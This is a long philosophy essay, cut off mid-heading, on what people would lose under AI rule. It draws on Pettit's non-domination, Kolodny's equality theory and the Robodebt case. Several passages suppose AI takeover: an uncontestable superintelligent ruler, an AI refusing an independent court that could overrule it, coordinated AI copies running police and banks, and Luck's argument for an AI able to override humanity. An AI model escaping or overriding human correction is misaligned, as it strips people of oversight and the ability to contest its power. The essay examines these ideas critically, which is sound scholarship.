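Some people deny that anyone can steer humanity's course. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides now. It compares humanity to a stream running down a valley. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this total determinism and argues that people can develop some technologies ahead of others. Mechanize and Drago both have AI businesses, but history offers some independent evidence on how much people can choose.

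Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it, with help from the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. People had set a goal for the whole world and achieved it, and the result could last as long as humanity does.

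However, no country gained an advantage over its rivals by keeping smallpox, so the campaign had little competitive pressure to overcome. Few people considered that as countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox, more people would become vulnerable to mpox, a related disease that the vaccine gives some protection against.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty behind the ban on CFCs, is a better test. CFCs were cheap and useful, so a country could gain by continuing to make them while others stopped. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with chemicals called HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs too.

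Here people overcame a competitive incentive and then corrected a side effect of their solution. But the problem involved a small group of chemicals for which industry could find affordable substitutes. The same governments have had much less success with carbon dioxide, which comes from the fuels that most of their economies run on.

The abolition of slavery comes closest to a deliberate change in humanity's long-run course. Slavery had become common without anyone choosing that it should, and it had existed in many societies for thousands of years. It was still making planters rich when Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. Britain then kept warships off West Africa for about sixty years to stop other countries' slave ships. Many people chose to end slavery, including enslaved people who rebelled, and one country after another abolished it, the last being Mauritania in 1981.

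Even so, historians disagree about how much industrialisation helped the abolitionists by making free labour more attractive. The abolitionists also did not choose the society that followed. British colonies replaced many of the freed workers with more than a million indentured labourers from India, who often worked under harsh conditions on the same plantations.

*The Choice Transition*, an essay on what shapes history, describes such efforts as partial successes. Supporters can't take all the credit, and large projects tend to have important unexpected effects over the following decades. The modern world, with its nuclear weapons and climate change, probably isn't what people in the 1870s wanted for their great-great-grandchildren. People's limited foresight, concern for the distant future and ability to coordinate are obstacles, but the essay argues that people have some of each and could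 have more.

Hanson unintentionally provides further evidence of this. He complains that the public in effect voted against nuclear energy and the genetic engineering of humans, and he worries that it will do the same to AI and then to the next big change. If he is right, people can sometimes refuse a technology that competition favours. Refusing one technology isn't the same as choosing humanity's future, but it does give people some influence over it.

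### Losing the potential for control

Two of Garfinkel's readers replied that humanity could lose the *potential* to control its future even if it had never had control. One suggested a stronger version, in which AI will take control one way or another, so shaping its arrival is humanity's first and last opportunity. That reader admitted that the stronger version was less likely to be true, because it claims more, but thought it would matter far more if true.

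The basic reply is sound. The Chinese farmer who has no free vote could likewise lose his chance of getting one. But how much someone loses in this way depends on how good the chance was, so we need to know whether humanity has any real prospect of control.

Chin and colleagues treat humanity's control over its future as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future it lives in. This requires humanity to be able to notice what is happening, decide what to do about it and act. It also needs enough resources and enough variety in its methods to cope with surprises, and its parts can't all be working against each other. The goals it can attain also change over time. For most of history, nobody could plausibly aim to put a person on the moon, but by the middle of the twentieth century engineers could.

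By these standards, humanity can already solve some global problems, as it did with the ozone layer. Whether it can direct the whole long-run course of history is much more doubtful. Chin and colleagues are more optimistic about the past than Garfinkel, since they think humanity has largely been in control. But they also say that humanity's goals emerge from billions of people interacting through markets and culture, without anybody setting them. That fits awkwardly with their definition, which requires someone to set the goals.

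People's ability to steer the long run could grow quickly, though. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people have had little control over the long run because they die, can't decide what their successors will value and can't build institutions that reliably follow their wishes. Advanced AI could remove these limits. For example, a government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and regularly consult the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

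MacAskill adds that constant upheaval in the past doesn't prove that upheaval will continue, because a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles. A government might also build permanent control in stages, using 10 years of secure power to secure the next 20, and then the 40 after that. He thinks it fairly likely that extensive control over the future will become possible this century. If so, AI rule could deprive people of a level of control that no earlier generation had.

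But a human government that used this power could also take it away from later generations. *The Choice Transition* quotes C. S. Lewis's warning that if one age could make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would be subject to its power. This is why Chin and colleagues' word "reset" is important. If the people of 2050 write a constitution that nobody can ever change, they will control the future, but the people of 2100 will have no more control than they would under AI rule.

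### What a shared capacity is worth to one person

The skeptic can still ask why this should matter to one person among eight billion. If that person has only a tiny share of a capacity that humanity has hardly used, she might seem to have almost no control.

But the benefits of a shared capacity don't have to shrink as more people share it. A girl born in India in 1985 did nothing to eradicate smallpox, yet she gets the whole benefit of never catching it. In 1950, humanity's capacity to eradicate the disease was largely unused because nobody had yet organised a worldwide campaign, but she would still have been worse off if somebody had destroyed that capacity then. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that humanity will do something during a person's lifetime that is worth $50,000 to her, the capacity to do it is worth $500 to her on average, whether she shares it with a million people or eight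 billion.

An AI that wanted to help people might have eradicated smallpox sooner than they did. Humanity's capacity to steer its own course therefore matters most to an ordinary person if AI systems would refuse to do what people wanted, or if people might come to want something nobody had foreseen. If she is sure neither will ever happen, she has little practical reason to care about that capacity. She might still want a chance to take part for its own sake, but that is a separate argument about influence.

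The capacity could also leave her worse off, because the people who used it might be a handful of rulers who made their own power permanent. Garfinkel himself notes that missing the chance to choose the future is bad only if the generation that missed it would have chosen something better than what happens anyway. Someone who expects a dictator to choose could reasonably prefer a kind AI, or even uncontrolled competition.

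So the history of farming and states doesn't show that she has nothing to lose. Humanity could steer its course, but how much she has to lose depends on who would do the steering and whether she and people like her could make them change course.

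## Being able to contest decisions

People can sometimes make a government reverse a decision even when they could never win a vote against it. A tenant can fight an eviction in court, and a patient can appeal if a public health service refuses to pay for her treatment. Both rely on *contestability*, the standing and practical means to challenge a decision before a body that can overturn it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people need contestability as well as elections to be free, and that no amount of good treatment can replace it.

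### The kindly master

Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination starts with a slave whose kind master lets him live where he likes and keep what he earns, and never punishes him. Pettit says this man isn't free, because he can do these things only while his master allows it, and nobody would stop the master if he changed his mind. That is hard to explain if freedom only means that nobody interferes with you. *Domination* means being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if the agent never uses it. Pettit takes the idea from the republican tradition, which runs from Cicero to the American revolutionaries. Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century writer in that tradition, said that a man who serves the gentlest master in the world is still a slave.

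Pettit applies this to governments in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. A dictator might treat his subjects well because he wants historians to admire him, but his subjects would be in trouble if he stopped caring what historians thought. A truly virtuous dictator would be more reliable, but he could still become corrupt or have moments of weakness, so his subjects would still depend on his will.

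Someone can interfere with you without dominating you. Suppose you keep spending too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only with a week's notice. If you ask for it on a Friday night and he refuses, he interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because he is acting on your terms. Pettit asks whether a state that taxes and punishes people could also act on their terms.

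He thinks it could if they shared control of it equally. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, draw three conditions from his work. Citizens need equal influence over who governs, which roughly means equal votes in competitive elections. Individuals and groups must be able to contest particular decisions, or the majority could treat them however it liked. And officials must act on reasons that everyone can accept as relevant, even if people weigh them differently. A minister can defend a new road by saying it will get ambulances to hospital faster, but not by saying it will help her brother's business.

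Pettit offers two rough tests of whether people have enough protection. People pass the *eyeball test* if they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The *tough-luck test* applies to governments. If the council rezones your street and your house loses value, you should be able to see this as bad luck, like a storm, rather than as the work of a will you had no part in controlling. You couldn't see it that way if a developer had bribed the council, or if you had no way to challenge the decision.

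Neither test depends on how likely you are to get your way. The homeowner who shrugs off the rezoning has still lost, and Pettit says she can't reasonably demand more control over the council than her neighbours have, because that would give her power over them. An American with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election could pass both tests, while a dictator's favourite adviser might influence policy every day and fail them because the dictator could have him arrested at any time. If Pettit is right, the skeptic's moral premise is mistaken, because people under AI rule lose a check on power that doesn't depend on their own power over results.

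The skeptic can reply that no actual government meets these conditions, and Pettit agrees that existing democracies meet them only partially. But domination comes in degrees, and *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes a view on which any amount of it makes a person less free. People who are only partly protected from domination can still lose the protection they have.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, doubts that a person controls a collective decision if her share of influence over it is tiny, and he can't see how it helps that everyone else's share is equally tiny. His doubt is reasonable for elections, but a person who takes the government to court has more than a tiny share in the result. She can get a decision about herself overturned even if most voters have never heard of her.

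### Deanna Amato's debt

In 2016 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the computer would count $1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight she claimed benefits. The welfare agency, Centrelink, then expected recipients to prove the calculation wrong, often with payslips several years old.

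Deanna Amato, who worked for a local council in Melbourne, learned of her supposed debt of roughly A$2,750 when the government took her tax refund to help pay it. The debt dated from 2012, when she was a student. She sued in the Federal Court, and Centrelink then checked her actual earnings and found that she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded the case. The court declared the original demand invalid because averaged income couldn't establish that she owed the money.

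The government stopped relying on averaging alone to raise debts. In 2020, while facing a class action, it promised to repay about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts.

Amato was one of about 16 million voters. The parties that had introduced Robodebt won the national election in May 2019 while it was still running, so her vote had done nothing to stop it. She didn't go on strike or threaten anyone. But she did need several things that are easy to take for granted:

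- a law that limited when the government could demand money;
- a court that was independent of Centrelink and could declare its decision invalid;
- reasons, because she couldn't attack the calculation without knowing how Centrelink had made it;
- records of what she had really earned;
- lawyers, whom she got from a public legal aid service;
- a government that would obey the court.

Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because people who challenged it often lacked one of these. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish his rulings, so Centrelink could keep using the method on everyone else. Madeleine Masterton sued before Amato did, but Centrelink reduced her debt to zero and then argued that the court had nothing left to decide.

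*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) also describes a scheme in Michigan that charged more than 40,000 people, 93% of them wrongly. The paper argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain their side, get a judgment from a human, hear the reasons for it and appeal. These protections can help people who have no vote. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that even for a suspension of ten days or less, a school must tell pupils what it accuses them of and, if they deny it, explain its evidence and hear their side.

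The same chapter imagines a disability scheme that offers people an extra $20 a month if they agree to let a machine-learning program end their benefits without appeal. Someone who agreed would be better off unless the program ended her benefits by mistake. This is close to the skeptic's bargain, in which people give up a check on power and live more comfortably. The chapter argues that courts should refuse to enforce such a deal, because the right to make your case to another person is part of the benefit.

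### Officials without a will

Sparks and Jayaram argue that automation could make people freer, even though Robodebt makes it look like a threat to freedom. Somebody has to decide what a law means in each case. In many countries, for example, a police officer can search anyone he reasonably suspects of a crime. Citizens may have had an equal say in this rule and may be able to complain afterwards, but the person being stopped still depends on the officer's judgment at the time.

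Moods and flattery don't affect a red-light camera. Under Pettit's definition, it can't dominate anyone because it isn't an agent. A well-designed system would also apply the same rule to everyone, so people could plan their lives around it. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that people who care about non-domination should welcome machines that replace officials' discretion.

The obvious objection is that the machine merely carries out the will of whoever installed it. They accept that this can happen. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, the public has no influence over the bankers, customers can't contest the result, and the algorithm may serve only the bank's interests. So they require that the public's representatives, or people they appoint, introduce the system, that citizens be able to contest its decisions, and that its designers let it consider only factors everyone can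 accept. Robodebt came from an elected government, but it was very hard to contest and used a calculation that the law didn't support. It could therefore leave people at the mercy of officials even though the computer itself had no intent to harm them.

Sparks and Jayaram also admit that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence was just. They suggest this is because people can blame or resent a judge, and she may feel it. She has power over them, but they can pass moral judgment on her in return. A person can criticise a computer program, but it makes little sense to resent one. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters, since society isn't like a marriage, but they think it may be a necessary part of living together as equals.

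Their argument probably does not extend from machines that apply laws to an AI that makes them. A red-light camera enforces a rule that somebody else chose, whereas a lawmaker has to decide questions that no existing rule answers, such as how much economic growth to give up for cleaner air. If the AI settles such questions by following goals that a few people gave it, those people rule through it, much as the bankers do through their algorithm. If it has goals of its own, the argument's main premise, that the machine has no will, no longer holds. In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they consider remote from their present concerns.

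Pettit's definition of an agent is broad enough to include a household robot that puts the furniture back in order every evening. To dominate people, an agent must also understand what choices they face and be able to interfere with those choices at will. An AI could hardly govern a country without understanding people's choices.

That leaves a robot with no will of its own that simply makes whatever laws people want. Pettit doubts that it could keep up with changes in technology, culture and what people want. This prediction may turn out to be wrong, but his other objection would still hold. People need some way to question whether to keep the robot, because otherwise later generations will live under the will of those who installed it.

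### A friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, we might never get it back, and that if we were lucky they might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. He imagines a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than people in almost every way) that genuinely cares about us.

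Sparrow says that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who aren't convinced must be able to stop them. A friendly AI might consult people about everything and listen carefully. But the usual assumption is that a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power, so people couldn't stop or overthrow it.

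He thinks a guarantee that the AI would never *want* to harm anyone wouldn't help much, because it still could if it wanted to, just as the kind master could. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such an AI or that it would count as a real agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own. People would also have reason to please the AI, as dogs please the people who feed them, so they would fail the eyeball test.

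Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Anyone who wants freedom should want to live without a dominator.
3. Anyone who wants to live without a dominator should hope that nobody ever builds a friendly superintelligence.
4. So we should hope that nobody ever builds one.

Luck doesn't dispute the second step, because Pettit defines freedom as not being dominated. The third step relies on the claim that even a friendly AI could interfere with people in ways they couldn't control. Luck tests this claim by replacing the AI with God. God could also interfere with anyone, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. God's perfect goodness wouldn't help, since Sparrow doesn't think goodness is enough. Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons apply to God as well, so anyone who accepts them should hope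 that God doesn't exist.

Luck suggests that people who do want God to exist should reject the first step. Suppose humans become rich and decadent and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. An AI that couldn't act against human interests would let them do it. Luck thinks it would clearly be better to have one that could, because it would step in. He says we should therefore want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He compares this to childhood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children couldn't get the care and intimacy they need unless their parents had some uncontrolled power over them.

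The comparison with God works only for people who would welcome God, and not everyone would. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God. The childhood example is weak too, since children grow up, and a court can take them away from parents who abuse them. Luck himself says that children and adults differ in important ways.

The example of the aliens is better, because no court or election would stop humanity if it were united behind an atrocity. But it shows only that people should sometimes want a power that could stop them. Luck doesn't show that they should want that power to run everything else too, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

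Luck's argument supports the skeptic less than it may seem to. The skeptic claims that ordinary people would lose almost nothing, while Luck accepts that people under a friendly superintelligence would be less free and argues that the loss might be worth it.

### Whether everyone already dominates everyone

A skeptic can also object that if, as Pettit's theory holds, an unchecked power to interfere is enough for domination, then any large enough group of your fellow citizens already dominates you. They could break down your door if they all decided to, so an AI that could do the same would add nothing new. Niko Kolodny, who co-wrote the example of the plebiscite on white supremacy, has raised similar points, and Simpson develops the objection in detail.

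Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. In one version, the first master wants to interfere and the other two are too kind to join in, so the slave depends on their goodwill. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave still isn't free, because he does as he likes only by their joint permission, and he would be wise to keep all three happy.

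Pettit could reply that in the second version no single master has the power to interfere. Kolodny describes a test that gives this result, though he doesn't endorse it. The test is whether one person would succeed if he decided to interfere and everyone else's wishes stayed the same. If all three masters are kind, none of them would succeed.

But Simpson points out that, by the same test, groups that clearly have power would lack it. Holidaymakers who can link arms to reach a drowning swimmer have the power to rescue him together, even though none of them could do it alone. Citizens, too, can overthrow a government only together. So Pettit seems to face a dilemma. If people who haven't yet organised can have power together, your neighbours dominate you, but if they can't, the people have no power to check the state, and it dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in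 Pettit's sense, and that people's freedom has to rely partly on their fellow citizens' virtue.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that wanting the same thing isn't enough for people to act together. Suppose two strangers who live near a park would each like to attack a woman who jogs there, but neither could do it alone. Each would have to know that the other wanted to, and know that the other knew it, and both would need to know of a plan. Neither can safely ask around for an accomplice. The jogger therefore has no reason to fear every possible pair of neighbours, and these pairs don't dominate her.

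However, a group can dominate someone if its members already understand one another. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer who walks into a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one of the white people tells her to leave, the others will help throw her out. They dominate her even if nobody tells her to leave, because they could throw her out whenever they wished.

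The same conditions explain how citizens can check a state without dominating one another. If people know that others will support them when they protest against an abuse of power, they can resist together, but that doesn't enable them to organise an attack on a random neighbour. Lovett and Pettit warn that citizens may lose the ability to resist together if the government frightens them, or if they are so comfortable that nobody expects anyone else to care. The latter could easily happen in the skeptic's future of secure comfort.

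Their answer implies that the three kind masters don't dominate the slave if they have never discussed him and have no plan, although Lovett and Pettit admit that he might have good reason to fear them. Many readers will find it hard to believe that a man with three masters is free of domination. Still, this objection doesn't show that everyone is in his position, since most people can walk into a café without worrying about what the other customers might do together.

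AI systems could act together much more easily than the strangers in the park. Copies of the same system could share information and agree on a plan within seconds. If millions of them ran a country's police, banks and power stations, they would be more like the customers in the segregated café, except that they might be friendly. People would be safe from them only as long as the systems had no wish to interfere.

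### Keeping anyone from capturing the state

Someone who doesn't share Pettit's idea of freedom can still worry about who might end up controlling the government. Bagg argues in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* that democracy is justified because it is the least dangerous system available. Its great advantage is that one person, group or class has a harder time capturing the state for their own use, and everyone else can recover more easily if that happens.

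Bagg compares democracy with political meritocracy, in which able officials choose their successors. The political theorist Daniel Bell defends such a system, modelled on an idealised version of China's. Bagg takes the proposal seriously, and imagines a future in which China has led the world in fixing the environment while the US Congress is still having the same fights.

His objection is that officials who choose their own successors will pass on their biases and protect their own interests. Scientists also choose their successors, but nobody controls all of science, so dissenters can usually find a place to work. Most scientific questions also have little effect on who gets money and power. In a democracy, the civil service is centralised and does affect who gets what, but voters can replace the politicians in charge of it. A political meritocracy has none of these protections. If a small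 group or a single leader takes it over, people may have no way to regain control short of a catastrophe.

Bagg accepts much of the skeptic's factual premise, including that a single vote has negligible power and that elections are a crude way to hold politicians to account. But he argues that when everyone has a vote, people with little money or influence can sometimes use the state to shift power in their own favour without organising a revolt. Even the threat of this can restrain the powerful. He therefore thinks ordinary people would lose something important if elections disappeared.

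AI rule could combine the features that worry Bagg most. One set of systems would decide how to distribute wealth and power, and might also design its own successors. Bagg thinks even a democratic world government would be too risky, because somebody might capture it and nobody outside it could resist.

But his argument is about risk. If people could be sure that an AI ruler would never serve itself or a faction, he would have much less reason to object to it, while Pettit would still object.

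### An AI that hears appeals

Suppose an AI governs a country and lets anyone appeal its decisions for free. It answers within an hour, explains itself in plain language and changes its mind in 40% of cases. But no court, election or strike could make it reverse a decision it wanted to keep.

Amato would probably have been better off under this ruler. It could have checked her payslips and cancelled her debt the same afternoon, without a lawsuit. Many other people paid the debts Robodebt assigned them because they didn't know how to fight them or couldn't face trying. The AI might help someone with an ordinary complaint about a benefit or a parking fine more than any court does now.

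Pettit imagines a similar case, in which a committee governs entirely by reasons that everyone accepts as relevant. People would have no complaint about how it made decisions, but he thinks they would still have one about its power, because nobody forces it to govern this way. He would have it face elections, independent auditors, courts and protests that made it increasingly hard to govern any other way.

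As the skeptic can point out, nobody can make a supreme court allow a particular appeal either. But in most democracies parliament can rewrite a law that the court has interpreted badly, voters or their representatives can amend the constitution, and there is some procedure for removing a corrupt judge. When one of these bodies gets something wrong, another can do something about it, whereas people have nobody else to turn to if the AI gets something wrong and won't admit it.

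The American colonists had a ruler that sometimes granted appeals. After they protested against the Stamp Act, Parliament repealed it in 1766. But Pettit notes that Parliament also passed the Declaratory Act, in which it claimed full power to make laws binding the colonies, and that this was one of the things that enraged the colonists. Parliament imposed new taxes on them the next year.

Centrelink also gave way in individual cases. It cancelled Masterton's debt when she sued, and it accepted Carney's rulings about the people who had appealed to him. It lost little by doing so, because it could keep the scheme going for everyone else. The 40% of appeals that the AI grants might likewise be the ones that don't interfere with its goals.

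A better test of whether people had any check on the AI would be an appeal that it had a reason to refuse, such as a request to set up an independent court with the power to overrule it. If it agreed and obeyed the court, people could contest its decisions and it would no longer be the ruler in this example. If it refused, they could appeal against the refusal, but only to the same AI.

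## Equal standing and the opportunity to influence decisions

An AI that refused to set up an independent court would at least refuse everyone alike, whereas governments that kept women from voting treated men and women differently. In November 1900, a woman in Boston could not vote for president, but her brother could. She missed five presidential elections before getting the vote in 1920.

If we count only her chance of deciding an election, she missed almost nothing. William McKinley won Massachusetts by about 20 points in 1900, so her brother's vote made no difference either. Even if all five races had been close enough to give a Massachusetts voter a 1 in a million chance of deciding the presidency, her chance of deciding at least one of them would have been only 1 in 200,000.

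Suppose her brother caught flu and spent election day in bed. He lost the same chance that day as she did, but nobody wronged him. This is a problem for the first step of the skeptical argument, that we should measure what AI rule takes from a person by the power she loses. By that measure, the law took as little from the woman as the flu took from her brother. A skeptic could maintain that the law took very little from her but still wronged her badly. The skeptic could then no longer infer from a small loss under AI rule that the wrong is small.

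Women also lost a great deal of power as a group, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Opponents of women's suffrage often said that wives would vote as their husbands did. Even if they were right, and every election would have had the same winner if women had voted, few people today would conclude that it was fine to exclude them.

### The vote as a mark of membership

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), six years before he proposed in the British Parliament that women be given the vote, the philosopher John Stuart Mill explained why it is wrong to exclude people from the vote. If the state can make someone pay taxes, fight and obey, he argued, it should tell him why, ask for his consent and count his opinion. Mill called it a "personal injustice" to leave him out unless doing so prevents some greater evil. He added that people are degraded, "whether aware of it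 or not", when others take unlimited power over their lives without consulting them.

People under a comfortable AI government might not have to pay taxes or fight, but they would still have to obey. Mill only partly supports their claim to a vote, though. He wanted to deny the vote to anyone living on poor relief, because he thought people who couldn't support themselves had no right to help themselves to other people's money. Under that rule, nobody could vote if an AI economy supported everybody.

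Shklar (1989) put more weight on respect, arguing in *American Citizenship* that the vote and the right to earn a living were the main sources of public respect in the United States. Because Americans had built a republic alongside slavery, a person without a vote or wages had a status uncomfortably close to a slave's. The vote showed that its holder was a full member of society, and having it mattered far more than using it. This helps explain why people fought for decades to win the vote and then often didn't use it, as in 1920, when only about a third of eligible women voted.

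If that is what the vote meant, the skeptic has a good reply. People feel insulted to lack a certificate of membership mainly when others have one. Some white suffragists, such as Elizabeth Cady Stanton, were furious that Black men and immigrants could vote while educated white women could not. Cambridge University insulted its women students by refusing them full degrees until 1948, but they would not have been insulted if it had stopped giving degrees to anyone. AI rule would take the vote from everyone, so it would not rank women below men or the poor below the rich.

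Washington, D.C., offers a partial test of this reply. In 1900 its residents could not vote for president or elect the city's government. Women and men there were equal in this respect, yet both had reason to complain. The skeptic can answer that both ranked below voters in the states, who elected the Congress that governed Washington. Under AI rule, no human electorate would rank above everyone else in that way.

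### Kolodny's defence of democracy

Niko Kolodny bases his theory of democracy on the idea that it is wrong for some people to rank below others. In *Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014), he first rejects several popular defences of democracy, and a skeptic could agree with much of what he says.

One of these defences is that democracy gives people what they want. But a king who followed opinion polls could do that too, and the losers of an election get what they voted against. Another is that democracy gives each person some control over the laws. But a single voter has hardly any, and Kolodny points out that if control were what mattered, we should hold a lottery for it. In a country of a million people, a lottery would give each person a one in a million chance of running everything alone, while an election gives a voter no chance of that.

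He is also unconvinced by the idea that the people control the laws as a body, because it isn't clear why a body has to be democratic to govern itself. An independent kingdom, for example, governs itself in one sense. He rejects the defence that democracy gives people a chance to do something worthwhile by taking part in politics, because people could learn a lot from debating one another even if no government acted on the result.

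Kolodny's own defence is that everyone has a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He suggests that we dislike being beneath others because we inherited something like the pecking order of other social animals, which language and self-awareness then transformed. Pettit explains that Kolodny's idea of inferiority is broader than domination. Someone can also be inferior because she has less power over third parties than another person has, or because people respect her less for no good reason.

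Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, gives examples of both. In one society, drivers often pick up white hitchhikers but never Black ones. They don't interfere with anyone by driving past, and no white hitchhiker has power over a Black one, but white hitchhikers can get something from other people that Black hitchhikers can't. In another, the law threatens harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people. The punishments deter equally well, so Black people are just as safe, but the law still treats them as less important.

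A state makes rules for everyone, enforces them and is difficult to escape. If some people have more opportunity than others to influence those rules, they have power over the rest. Kolodny therefore thinks people can live under a state as equals only if they have an *equal opportunity for influence*. This includes an equal vote and roughly equal access to the money and free time people need to inform themselves and persuade others. It doesn't include an equal chance of getting one's way. Similarly, two people can have the same opportunity to get a job even though each reduces the other's chances by applying.

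The size of the opportunity does not matter on this view. The woman in Boston has a complaint because her brother could help choose the people who made her laws and she could not, whether his chance of deciding the election was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Kolodny can accept nearly all of the skeptic's factual premise and still conclude that the law seriously wronged her.

*Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* uses the same claim against inferiority to explain why workers object to being bossed around, why officials must not be corrupt and why discrimination is wrong. *Democracy and Social Equality*, by contrast, doubts that this claim can explain even why democracy matters. It argues that unequal political power often accompanies social inequality but isn't a form of it. For example, a Canadian who works in Chicago can't vote there, but her neighbours may treat her as an equal in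 every other way.

Kolodny could say that her neighbours do have power over her, but that her freedom to go home makes this power much less objectionable. He allows that such factors can temper an inequality of power. This factor would be missing if AI systems ran the world, because nobody could leave.

### When all humans are equally powerless

Under AI rule, all humans might have an equal opportunity to influence the laws because none of them would have any. Kolodny thinks that people who are equally powerless over their customs and institutions still have a complaint about inferiority if those institutions give some of them more power or respect than others. But he doesn't think people are inferior merely because they live under norms they can't control. If the AI treated all humans alike, none of them could complain of ranking below another human.

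Rich people in today's democracies have more opportunity for influence than poor people, so on Kolodny's theory the poor already have a complaint. An AI could remove that complaint by taking away everyone's influence, which would make Millidge's median worker and his technology billionaire political equals.

Kolodny thinks people also have claims to the means of living a fulfilling life and claims against invasion of their bodies and property, but the skeptic assumes that the AI would respect those claims. Pettit notes that Kolodny also accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, though he considers subordination to another person more obviously objectionable. Anyone who objected to AI rule because the AI is an alien power would be returning to something like Pettit's complaint about domination.

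Perhaps all humans would instead be subordinate to the AI. Kolodny's theory seems to exclude this, because he says that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. According to Pettit, Kolodny calls it a kind of category mistake to think that a person could rank below a collective body. This is plausible for states and companies. A Belgian may resent her government, but it would be odd to say that she ranks below Belgium.

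An AI ruler might be more like a person than like Belgium, though, since it could give orders, hold conversations and remember who had flattered it. In Kolodny's theory, unequal power amounts to subordination only if it shows up in how the parties treat each other, as it does when the stronger one uses or welcomes the power, or when the weaker one submits with fear or gratitude. People whom an AI kept in comfort might well be grateful to it.

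Suppose visitors from another planet conquer the Earth, govern it kindly and treat all humans alike. The visitors were born and grew up as we do, so they are natural individuals. It would be hard to deny that they had made humans their inferiors. Now suppose that engineers build an AI that thinks, talks and governs exactly as the visitors would. If humans rank below the visitors, it seems arbitrary to say that they don't rank below the AI just because it came from a factory.

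Some forms of AI rule would have no such ruler. The philosophers Adam Lovett (not the Lovett who wrote with Pettit) and Jake Zuehl imagine a reliable deity who creates an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws when people enter the current social conditions. If the algorithm has no mind, nobody ranks below it, so on Kolodny's theory the people living under it would have no complaint about inferiority.

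The systems people actually build may fall somewhere between the visitors and the tide table. Noema's *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality* proposes a test for whether an AI could be our equal. The AI must genuinely persuade us to form a transparent relationship with it, and fooling us into thinking it is one of us is not enough. An AI that could be our equal in this way could presumably be our superior too.

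The more AI systems resemble people, the easier it is to see humans as inferior to them. This is awkward for a skeptic who argues, as Matthew Barnett does, that the rise of AI could be good because AI systems may deserve moral consideration.

### When a few people direct the AI

If a few people, say twelve, set the AI's goals, it no longer matters whether an AI can be a social superior. Everyone else then has the same complaint as the woman in Boston, whose brother could influence the laws when she couldn't.

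Equal powerlessness would also be hard to achieve even if there were no obvious ruling group. The engineers who maintained the AI and the owners of its data centres would need to have no more opportunity to influence it than anyone else. If people knew that one engineer could change the AI's goals, they would have reason to try to please her, even if she never did so.

Kolodny's theory has a stranger implication if the twelve can revise the goals while they live, and have arranged for the goals to become permanent when the last of them dies. Everyone else ranks below the last survivor until he dies. After that, nobody ranks below anybody, because people can be inferior only to someone with whom they have a real relationship, and they can't have one with the dead. Yet the same AI still applies the same rules, which nobody can now ever change. Few people would think that their main complaint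 had gone away, which suggests that subordination to other people is only part of what is wrong with having no say.

Under this theory, an AI could hold office. Elected politicians have more power than the people who elect them, and Kolodny thinks this is compatible with equality if they try to do what counts as the people's will, such as by carrying out the platform they won on. He thinks a politician could even follow her own judgment if voters had clearly elected her for that reason, though he considers this very unrealistic. By the same reasoning, voters could elect an AI to carry out a programme, and vote it out later, without becoming anyone's inferiors. But if the AI defied voters for their own good, its decision would be undemocratic even if it was right.

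### A right without a duty

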